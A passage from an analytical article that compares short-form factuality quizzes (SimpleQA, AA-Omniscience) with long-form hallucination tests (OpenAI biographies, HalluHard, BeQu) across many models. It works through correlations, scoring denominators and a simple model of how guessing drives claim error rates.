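But that reader could not have predicted o3's high error rate in biographies from any of the quiz scores. Compared with GPT-4o, o3 had higher accuracy (54% against 44%), fewer wrong answers per question (46% against 52%) and a lower error rate among the questions it attempted (46% against 54%, own calculation). Yet its biographies had more than four times GPT-4o's claim error rate. o3 also did better than gpt-5-main on the quiz and worse in biographies, although their quiz error rates were closer.

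The quiz did predict o4-mini's poor result on biographies. The model answered 75% of the quiz questions wrongly and also had the highest biography error rate. Both o3 and o4-mini almost never declined a question. The same was true of the Mistral models in HalluLens, which had the lowest precision in long text. But rarely declining doesn't reliably indicate inaccurate long text, since GPT-4o declined only 4% of questions and its biographies were much more accurate.

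### How little seven related models can establish

The next table gives the rank correlation between each of three quiz scores and the claim error rate across 7 models (own calculations). A positive value means that models with better quiz scores tended to make fewer errors in long text.

| Quiz ranking | Biographies | LongFact objects | LongFact concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
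| Error per question | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Error among attempts | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.11 |

The correlation between quiz accuracy and biography error rate is close to zero. The seven models form 21 pairs, one of which is tied on biography errors. In 11 of the other 20, the model with the higher quiz accuracy had the lower biography error rate, which is about what chance would give. The model with the lower error per question had the lower biography error rate in 14 of the 20.

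The two error-based scores predicted precision better than accuracy did in HalluLens, and they also do better in OpenAI's biographies, which is mildly encouraging. This pattern doesn't hold in the LongFact object prompts, where error per question has no correlation with long-form errors.

These coefficients are all imprecise. Calculated with the method used for HalluLens, the 95% interval for 0.16 runs from about −0.7 to 0.8, and the interval for 0.54 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. With seven models, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.75 before its interval excludes zero. The results are compatible with the 0.49 found for accuracy in HalluLens, with no relationship, or with a moderately negative one.

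Removing a single model can also change the correlation between accuracy and biography errors a lot. It rises to 0.49 without gpt-5-thinking-mini and falls to −0.20 without gpt-5-thinking (own calculations, 6 models each).

The uncertainty about the quiz's denominator matters much less. If OpenAI divided wrong answers by attempted questions instead of all questions, biography errors would have a correlation of 0.54 with the quiz's error rate among attempts and 0.49 with its error rate per question. Their correlation with accuracy would stay the same.

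Most of the models perform about equally well on the concept prompts. Five of the seven have claim error rates between 0.8% and 1.1%, and three of those are tied at 0.9%. A slightly different set of prompts could easily reorder them, so the −0.33 for accuracy isn't good evidence that better quiz scores lead to more factual errors in long-form text. o3 has by far the highest error rate on the concept prompts, whereas o4-mini has the highest on the other two sets.

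As in HalluLens, the models also aren't independent of each other. Here, one company built all of them. Their biography error rates group by generation and type. The three GPT-5 reasoning models have rates from 3.7% to 7.8%, the two older reasoning models have rates of 24.2% and 37.7%, and the two models that answer directly have rates of 5.6% and 6.9%.

Quiz accuracy is a better guide to biography errors within the two groups of reasoning models. The more accurate o3 made fewer errors than o4-mini, and both gpt-5-thinking and its mini version made fewer than nano. The ranking does not hold between generations. The evidence is weak because each group has so few models, but it suggests that a quiz may work better for comparing different sizes of one model than for comparing models trained in different ways.

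The contrast between o3 and gpt-5-thinking refutes the claim that models with equal quiz accuracy must make similar numbers of errors in long text, whatever the values of these coefficients. But a single counterexample can't show how common such cases are.

### What web access does to the gaps

OpenAI repeated the long-form tests on the five reasoning models with browsing switched on. The figures below combine OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* with the results from memory. Both are percentages of claims with errors.

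| Model | Biographies: off | Biographies: on | Objects: off | Objects: on | Concepts: off | Concepts: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| o3 | 24.2 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| o4-mini | 37.7 | 5.1 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

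Browsing removed at least about three quarters of each model's biography errors and narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 34 percentage points to under 5. The choice of model therefore affects the expected number of errors much less with web access than without it.

In relative terms, though, browsing barely helped o3 catch up. Its biography error rate was 6.5 times gpt-5-thinking's without browsing and 5.7 times with it. If o3 had only lacked knowledge, looking things up should have closed more of the gap. The figures suggest that o3 also differed in how it used what it found or in how readily it stated things it hadn't checked, but they can't show which.

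Browsing helped much less on the concept prompts, perhaps because few of those claims were wrong to begin with. o4-mini's error rate on these prompts even rose, from 2.3% to 3.1%. On the biographies, o4-mini and o3 swapped ranks, so o3 had the highest error rate of the five models on all three sets with browsing on.

OpenAI ran SimpleQA only without the web, so there are no comparable results for the quiz. Haas and colleagues gave models tools and got nearly perfect scores on their cleaned-up version. A quiz can't rank models that all score close to 100%, but the long-form test still separated o3 from gpt-5-thinking by a factor of more than five. A quiz of this type is therefore unlikely to predict how models with web access rank on long-form text.

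With browsing on, the models and the grader could both search the web and may often have found the same pages. If a page was wrong, a model could repeat the mistake and the grader could confirm it. The low error rates with browsing may therefore be somewhat understated.

### Whether length, the grader or the subjects could explain the gap

One possible explanation for o3's errors is that it wrote more. Suppose gpt-5-thinking writes a biography with 20 claims, of which 3.7% are wrong. If o3 wrote the same 20 and added 16 that were more obscure, half of them false, its overall error rate would be about 24%. It would then be just as reliable on the main facts, and its higher error rate would come from the extra claims.

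OpenAI doesn't report the number of claims per biography, so nobody outside the company can check this directly. The only related figures don't support it. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations with browsing on, o3 averaged 7.7 correct claims per answer and gpt-5-thinking 7.2, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. That gap is much smaller than the 80% difference in length that the example requires. But people don't often ask ChatGPT for a stranger's biography, and o3 may behave differently when they do.

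Even if length fully explained why the two tests disagree, the quiz would still have failed to predict the error rate. The model determines how much it writes, and readers of o3's biographies get the extra claims along with the rest. The explanation would, however, suggest asking for shorter answers as a remedy.

A more obvious concern is that o3 graded its own output. Like the Llama graders in HalluLens, o3 may have given higher marks to text that resembled its own, and it may also make the same factual mistakes when it grades as when it writes. Either bias would make o3's error rate look too low, so the real gap between o3 and gpt-5-thinking could be larger than the published one. If o3 was lenient towards OpenAI's models in general, the leniency would affect all seven, so it would distort comparisons with other companies' models more than comparisons among these.

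The grader could also have marked true claims as false. OpenAI reports 75% agreement with human checkers for the grader it used on ChatGPT conversations, but no such check for this one. Only 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's biography claims were marked wrong, so if the grader rejects true claims about equally often for every model, it can't do so much more than 4% of the time. That would still leave about 20 percentage points of o3's rate unexplained. To account for them, the grader, which is o3 itself, would have to reject true claims more often when they are written in its own style.

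Training is harder to rule out as an explanation. OpenAI made a particular effort to reduce errors on complex, open-ended questions when it trained GPT-5, and it then reported the largest gains on those questions. OpenAI doesn't say whether the training used a similar grader. If it did, the new models may have learned partly to write claims that such a grader accepts. Special training can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o was built before that effort and still made far fewer biography errors than o3.

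The two tests also differ in difficulty, since SimpleQA is hard by design and the biographies are about people notable enough to have Wikipedia pages. A small model may correctly state where a well-known politician was born and what offices they held, but fail to name the winner of an obscure engineering award in 2010. This is a good explanation for how nano could get only 11% of SimpleQA right and still write biographies in which more than nine claims in ten were correct.

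The difference in difficulty explains why error rates are lower in the biographies than in the quiz, and why weak models are closer to strong ones in the biographies, but it does not explain why o3 had the second-highest error rate there. Easier subjects should have helped o3 too, and it had one of the best quiz scores in the group, answering far more of the obscure questions correctly than nano did.

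### Whether later system cards show the same split

All of these models were old by late 2026. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can't be compared on the same pair of tests using the sections on factual errors in their recent cards, because each company now reports only one of the two kinds of test there.

OpenAI has moved towards testing factual accuracy on real conversations. The card for its December 2025 model, *GPT-5.2*, reports claim errors on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, according to *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's commentary on that model's card. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports results on flagged conversations, showing whether a new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user complained about. Its section on hallucinations has no SimpleQA score or biography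 results to compare with these.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, relies on a short-form test, AA-Omniscience, in its section on factual hallucinations. Fable and Mythos are versions of the same model with different safeguards. The test covers 41 topics, and models answer its questions from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, was practically unchanged. The GPT-5 results give no firm basis for predicting whether a model that changed in this way would make more or fewer errors in long answers.

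xAI tests longer answers. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) announcement includes an error rate for 500 biography questions, which the models answered with web search. The rate fell from 9.89% for the previous fast model to 2.97%, as reported in VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web*. The announcement has no short-form factual quiz to compare it with.

The nearest thing to a newer pair is in xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6. One internal test measures how often a model makes unsupported claims in a single response to a request for information. The other, DeepSearchQA, asks questions that take several searches to answer and compares the answers with a reference. Four models have scores on both:

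| Model | DeepSearchQA accuracy | Unsupported-claim rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 1.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 85.3% | 0.98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 3.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 81.6% | 1.7% |

The rank correlation is 0.6 (own calculation, 4 models), but a random ordering would give a correlation at least that high about one time in five. The result also has little bearing on whether a memory quiz predicts errors, because DeepSearchQA also tests searching, whereas SimpleQA without the web tests memory. xAI doesn't specify whether the second column is a share of claims or of responses. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives nearly the same unsupported-claim rates for the three models that were out by then.

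xAI describes Grok 4.6 as its most capable model to date, but it had a higher unsupported-claim rate than Grok 4.5 and did worse on DeepSearchQA. On these two tests, the short answers and the longer ones got worse together, unlike those of o3 and gpt-5-thinking. These cards don't show whether any 2026 model repeats o3's combination of a strong score on a memory quiz and error-filled biographies.

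## Public leaderboards of 2026 models

Independent testers run the same test on models from many companies, including models newer than those in OpenAI's report. Their results disagree sharply on Claude Haiku 4.5. It had the lowest "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, a large new quiz, when the quiz launched. But in HalluHard, which checks the claims in long answers, it had the third-highest rate of unsupported claims out of 17 entries. Much of this disagreement comes from the denominator the quiz uses to calculate its hallucination rate.

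### What AA-Omniscience counts

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis released the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. The team tested the questions on models from several companies to keep the set difficult. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8.

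Models answer from memory and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Epoch AI, by contrast, now tells models to guess on SimpleQA Verified. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labels each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer of 25 to the coke question counts as partially correct.

Artificial Analysis publishes three scores:

- accuracy = correct / all questions
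- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The current leaderboard page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has the same formula for the hallucination rate. The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. GPT-5's rate of 81% means that when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time and otherwise declined or gave a partly correct answer. It doesn't mean that 81% of all its answers were wrong. Other publishers use "hallucination rate" for different fractions, so "AA rate" is a safer name for this one.

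Multiplying the AA rate by the share of questions a model didn't get right gives its error rate per question. For GPT-5, that is 81% of 61%, or about 49%. The next table shows the results for four models from the launch, in percent. We calculated the last two columns from rounded figures, and the last one ignores partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | AA rate | Error per question | Error among attempts |
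|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 81 | 49 | 56 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 48 | 31 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 26 | 22 | 58 |

Haiku has by far the lowest AA rate of the four, and it gave the fewest wrong answers per question. But when it answered, it was wrong at least as often as GPT-5. Its AA rate is low because it often declined to answer, so the rate is a poor measure of how reliable its answers were.

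The AA rate also penalises models for knowing more. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, while another gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 60. Both gave 20 wrong answers, but the first has an AA rate of 20/40, or 50%, and the second 20/80, or 25%. The first model's rate is twice as high because it answered more questions correctly, which left fewer to decline.

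Current models show the same split. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and rescored the models. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, at 68%, with a net score of 46. The difference between these two numbers is its share of wrong answers, about 22% of all questions, which makes its AA rate roughly 69% (own calculation). Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and an AA rate of 11%. Those figures imply an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers on about 5% of questions, less than a quarter of Claude Fable 5.1's share (own calculation).

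A model can get a nearly perfect AA rate by declining almost every question, even if it could answer very few correctly. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues point out a milder version of this problem in the net score. A model that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36 at launch.

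### What HalluHard counts

For *HALLUHARD* (February 2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One of the law questions is whether a witness may testify that a mechanic accused of assault had talked the night before about leaving to visit his mother a thousand miles away. After the model under test answers, a second model in the role of the user generates a follow-up question, then another after the next answer, so each conversation has three answers.

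Every request tells the model to support its factual claims with citations in the text. A grader built on GPT-5-mini extracts the claims and their citations. It searches the web, opens the cited pages or PDFs where it can, and checks whether each source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, as does a claim that its source supports only in part.

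Earlier graders such as SAFE use only the short snippets from search results, so they can miss a detail buried in a table or footnote. Two annotators spent about ten hours each checking about 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The new grader matched their verdicts on whether the source supported the claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The sample is small and covers only one subject, but the improvement is in the expected direction.

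To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, and checked five randomly chosen claims per answer. In programming, the grader reads the whole answer and fails it if it contains even one non-existent package, function or argument. The overall average therefore mixes shares of claims with shares of answers, so it isn't strictly a claim error rate.

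The table gives the published results in percent, from best to worst. All the models date from 2025. "GPT-5" and "GPT-5.2" without a suffix ran with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
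| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8 | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 51.8 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.5 | 52.0 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 75.8 | 56.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 67.8 |
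| GPT-5-mini | 75.9 | 63.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8 | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | 77.1 | 67.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 |
| Kimi K2-thinking | 80.1 | 70.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |

These rates are far higher than the 3.7% of biography claims that OpenAI marked wrong for gpt-5-thinking. HalluHard's questions cover narrower subjects, and most of the models had to recall their citations from memory. The grading is also much stricter. A true statement with the wrong year in its citation fails, so an 87% rate on research questions doesn't mean that 87% of what the model wrote was false.

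Within each company's range, larger and newer models did better on HalluHard. GPT-5 beat GPT-5-mini, which beat GPT-5-nano, and Anthropic's Opus beat Sonnet, which beat Haiku. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published sizes, the bigger ones had higher quiz accuracy but not consistently lower AA rates. This suggests that HalluHard will agree better with quiz accuracy than with the AA rate.

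### Where the quiz and HalluHard part

The quiz's launch material, including the announcement *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025), gives AA rates for three models that Fan and colleagues also tested.

| Model | AA rate | HalluHard average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 81% | 64.8% |

The two rankings are exact opposites, but three models are far too few for a useful correlation coefficient, and Sonnet and GPT-5 are practically tied on HalluHard.

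The gap between Haiku and GPT-5 is more reliable. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while Fan and colleagues ran it at medium. Effort can matter a great deal for some models. GPT-5.2's rate on the legal questions fell from 46.4% with reasoning off to 25.7% at high effort, though Opus 4.5's hardly changed between low and high. But even with reasoning off, GPT-5 did better than Haiku in all four HalluHard subjects, so a difference in effort can't explain the reversal.

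Someone choosing between these two models for long answers could have used any of four quiz scores. Accuracy (39% against 16%) favors GPT-5, as HalluHard does. Error among attempts is nearly tied. Error per question and the AA rate both strongly favor Haiku. In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, accuracy also fell from gpt-5-thinking to mini to nano, and the HalluHard results get worse in the same order, although Fan and colleagues ran the two small models with minimal reasoning.

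In HalluLens, by contrast, the quiz's error rates predicted long-form precision slightly better. The few models from HalluHard are too small a sample to overturn that result, but they make it harder to recommend one quiz score for every kind of long text.

A more recent pair of models shows a similar reversal. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026) quotes AA rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 86% for GPT-5.5. In xAI's test of requests for information, GPT-5.5 had a lower rate of unsupported claims than Claude Opus 4.8 (1.1% against 3.4%). This is weaker evidence than the Haiku case because the AA figures are second-hand and xAI's denominator is unclear.

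The post also lists an AA rate of 28% for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 48% for Claude Fable 5. On the later version of the leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published before October, Fable 5 at maximum effort had an accuracy of 65% but was not among the top three on net score, where third place was 43. It must therefore have answered at least about 21% of the questions incorrectly, for an AA rate of 59% or more (own calculation). The 48% presumably comes from another setting or an earlier run.

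GLM-5.2 has the lower AA rate on either figure. HalluHard's February results include neither model, but the older GLM-4.7 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.5, at 77.1% against 60.0%. If the newer models resemble their predecessors, this would be another case where the model that is more cautious on short questions writes more unsupported claims. Checking this would require results for the same model version and effort setting on both leaderboards, because Fable 5's rate varies so much.

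### BeQu asks for everything a model knows

HalluHard's questions still steer the model towards particular facts, whereas *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) introduces a test, BeQu, that leaves the choice of facts open. Each prompt names something that has a Wikipedia article, such as a person, a building or a railway line, and requests every fact the model can recall about it. The answer is a list of structured statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The instructions allow an empty list if the model has no knowledge of the topic. The answers are long but aren't prose, so BeQu falls between short-form and long-form tests.

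In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski ran 20 models on 500 subjects, five times each. They had collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web pages as reference texts for each subject. Google's Gemma 4 26B judged whether the ten most relevant passages supported a statement, contradicted it or left it unsettled. Precision is the share of statements that the passages supported. Recall is the share of facts drawn from the reference texts that follow from the model's list, so it doesn't depend on a chosen number K.

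The table shows ten of the 20 models, in percent.

| Model | Supported (precision) | Unsettled | Contradicted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7 | 14.9 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 4.2 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 26.3 | 2.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1 | 28.2 | 4.7 | 26.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.8 | 28.0 | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 61.2 | 36.8 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 36.0 | 5.8 | 24.5 |
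| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5 | 37.3 | 18.2 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3 | 56.7 | 4.1 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.5 | 55.2 | 7.4 | 24.6 |

GPT-5 Nano was the most precise of the 20 models but recovered less than a tenth of the reference facts. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, but its precision was less than half of GPT-5 Nano's. Across the 20 models, the rank correlation between precision and recall is ρ = 0.06 (own calculation), with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.5, so no quiz score could predict both rankings well.

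About 61% of Gemini 3 Flash's statements lacked support, compared with 33% of GPT-5.4's, so its error rate is much higher if every unsupported statement counts as an error. But the reference texts contradicted only 4.1% of its statements, slightly less than the 4.7% for GPT-5.4. Its other unsupported statements may be true, false or too vague to check.

Many of the claims for which the grader finds no support are probably true. When Giordano and Razniewski expanded the collection for 100 subjects from 20 web pages to 200, they found that the 20 pages held on average only 41% of the information in the 200. A model can therefore easily give an obscure but correct detail that the reference texts lack. The grader also receives only ten passages at a time, so it sometimes misses support elsewhere in the collection.

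Counting only contradicted statements can also miss errors, because invented details about obscure subjects are hard to contradict. One model gave 1977 as the birth year of the cinematographer Robbie Ryan, and the grader could catch the error because Wikipedia gives 1970. The grader might not be able to settle an invented detail about a minor railway line. Ranking the 20 models by lowest contradiction rate gives a correlation of 0.74 with the precision ranking (own calculation). The two rankings broadly agree, but they place GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash in opposite orders.

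The grader matched human judgement on 83% of a small sample, roughly as often as the other automatic graders. That accuracy is much too low to distinguish models whose rates of contradicted statements differ by a point or two.

A model that often declines quiz questions can still have lower precision in BeQu than one that rarely does. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined most of Epoch AI's bare SimpleQA Verified questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined almost none. In BeQu, Haiku's precision was six points lower than Gemini's, and the reference texts contradicted Haiku's statements more than twice as often. Gemini also covered about twice as many of the reference facts.

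GPT-5 Nano's results are the hardest to reconcile, because it had the highest precision in BeQu and the worst average in HalluHard. Part of the reason may be that it used medium reasoning effort in BeQu and minimal effort in HalluHard. The bigger reason is probably that a model can skip subjects it doesn't recognise in BeQu, and skipped subjects don't count towards its precision. The larger GPT-5 Mini produced statements about only 316 distinct subjects, so it must have returned nothing for more than a third of the 500. HalluHard gives a model much less opportunity to avoid unfamiliar subjects.

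Even a single model's rank can change with its effort setting. When Giordano and Razniewski raised Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high effort, it produced 23 statements per subject instead of 11 and left 15 subjects empty instead of 90. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while its precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. Compared with the other 19 models' main results, it fell from fourth to ninth place in precision (own calculation). Effort made much less difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

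### Subjects, citations, turns and the option to decline

The quiz and the long tests differ in more than answer length, so something other than length might cause the reversals.

Subject matter is unlikely to explain the discrepancy in HalluHard's case. AA-Omniscience also covers law, health, software and science, though with different questions. Among HalluHard's 15 entries without web search, the correlation between models' results in two subjects ranges from 0.72 (medicine and programming) to 0.96 (research and medicine; own calculations). The lower values involve programming, where the unit of scoring also differs. Several entries are versions of the same model, which probably raises the correlations. Still, a model that ranks as low as Haiku tends to rank low in every subject.

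The subject matters more when models have similar scores. On the launch version of the quiz, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. In BeQu, people were the weakest subject by F1 for all three models that Giordano and Razniewski tested by category. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, and for at most 16 in any other category. Long-form tests typically use biographies, so models that often decline to answer about people may score differently on them than they would on tests about, say, historical events.

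Citations are a more serious complication because HalluHard can mark a true claim as failed if its reference is bad. Fan and colleagues report reference failures separately for two models on the research questions. Subtracting these from the total gives the share of claims whose reference was right but whose source didn't support them (own calculation, in percent).

| Model | Bad reference | Good reference, unsupported claim | Total |
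|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |

Without web search, bad references make up more than a third of the failures for both models. A quiz with one-line answers doesn't test whether a model can recall a citation, so it can't be expected to predict these failures. Excluding claims with bad references doesn't change the order of the two models. The sources failed to support about 66% of GPT-5.2-thinking's remaining claims and 74% of Opus 4.5's (own calculation).

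Web search changes the order. It removed most of the bad references for both models, but GPT-5.2-thinking still attached unsupported claims to real sources almost as often as before, while Opus did so half as often and moved well ahead. Fan and colleagues think the models' choice of sources explains this. GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models couldn't open, and Opus cited more encyclopedias. Short-form tests of recall don't measure how models choose sources.

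In the three-turn conversations, error rates rose in later answers in law, research and medicine, which Fan and colleagues attribute to models building on their own mistakes. In programming, the rates fell because the follow-up questions became narrower. On the research questions, about 20% of GPT-5.2's incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later, compared with about 4% of Opus 4.5's. The effect therefore differs between models, so a ranking based only on first answers would be a fairer comparison with a short-form quiz.

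One organisation runs every part of Google's FACTS suite, but comparing model rankings on its knowledge and grounding tests would not isolate the effect of answer length. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes these tests as two of four parts. The first tests parametric knowledge, the facts a model learned in training. The grounding test asks a model to summarise a document or answer questions about it without making things up. A model can do well on grounding while knowing nothing about the subject, because the document contains the facts. Any difference between the two rankings could therefore come from the presence of the document or from the length of the answers.

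A side experiment in HalluHard comes closest to testing the effect of format. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure things, such as the dimensions of a painting in a local gallery, and some about things that don't exist, such as a mountain called Everbriar. Models declined to answer far more often than they did in the long conversations. They also declined questions about invented artworks and papers more reliably than questions about real but obscure ones, where they tended to guess.

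With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 declined more short questions and DeepSeek's model declined fewer. The short questions were not versions of the long ones, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of format. But the results may explain why the AA rate predicts long-form error rates so poorly, since that rate depends heavily on how often a model declines.

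## Why a model can lead a quiz and write more unsupported claims

Every model gets the same 4,326 SimpleQA questions, including many about facts it would never have mentioned unprompted. A request for a biography leaves open which facts to include and how many. If a model can't recall the year of a wedding, its text may omit the wedding, mention it without a date, or give a year anyway. Two models that recall the same facts can therefore write texts with very different error rates, and a model that recalls more facts than another can still write the less reliable text.

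### Known claims and guesses

Some simple arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose a text contains *k* claims that the model knows, all of them correct, and *g* guesses, each with a chance *q* of being right. Suppose also that the grader makes no mistakes. On average, *g*(1 − *q*) of the *k* + *g* claims will be wrong, so

claim error rate = *g*(1 − *q*) / (*k* + *g*)

A model's claim error rate is the share of its claims that are guesses, multiplied by the chance that a guess is wrong. Knowledge affects the rate only by changing that share. If a model learns twice as many facts but also makes twice as many guesses, the rate stays the same.

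In an invented example, model A gets 55 questions right and 45 wrong on a 100-question quiz, while model B gets 35 right and 10 wrong, and declines 55. Both then write a biography of the same person. A's biography contains 50 claims based on learned facts and 20 guesses, while B's contains 33 such claims and 2 guesses. One guess in five is right, so *q* = 0.2.

- A's claim error rate = 20 × 0.8 / 70 = 16 / 70 = 22.9%
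- B's claim error rate = 2 × 0.8 / 35 = 1.6 / 35 = 4.6%

Model A scores 20 points higher than Model B on quiz accuracy, but its claim error rate is five times as high. The quiz's other scores could have been used to partly predict this, since A got 45% of its attempts wrong, compared with 22% for B.

F1 at *K* can put A back ahead of B. With *K* = 50, A's 54 supported claims (the 50 it knew and 4 lucky guesses) give it full recall and an F1 of 0.87. B has about 33 supported claims, for a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.79. But B is ahead for any *K* up to 41. The choice of *K* also affects real scores. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that setting *K* from a different pool of models could change F1 by more than 0.1 for identical responses.

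The next table keeps A's 50 known claims and varies only the number of guesses.

| | Total claims | Claim error rate | F1 at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no guesses | 50 | 0% | 1.00 |
| A, 3 guesses | 53 | 4.5% | 0.98 |
| A, 4 guesses | 54 | 5.9% | 0.97 |
| A, 10 guesses | 60 | 13.3% | 0.93 |
| A, 20 guesses | 70 | 22.9% | 0.87 |
| A, 40 guesses | 90 | 35.6% | 0.78 |
| B, 2 guesses | 35 | 4.6% | 0.79 |

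A has the lower error rate when it makes up to three guesses, and the higher one from the fourth guess on. It keeps the higher F1 until it makes 40 guesses, so from 4 to 39 guesses A has both the higher F1 and the higher share of false claims.

OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini are real models much like A and B. *Why language models hallucinate*, an OpenAI blog post, uses them to show how accuracy can mislead, because o4-mini was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If *q* is 0.2, guesses would have to make up about 47% of o4-mini's claims and 5% of gpt-5-thinking-mini's to produce their biography error rates of 37.7% and 3.7% (own calculation). The formula is consistent with these error rates, but nobody has counted the guesses, so it doesn't prove that guessing caused the errors.

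### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that one reason models guess is that the usual way of grading makes guessing the best policy. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and declining to answer earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

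A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If each one costs *L* points, a guess earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than zero only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

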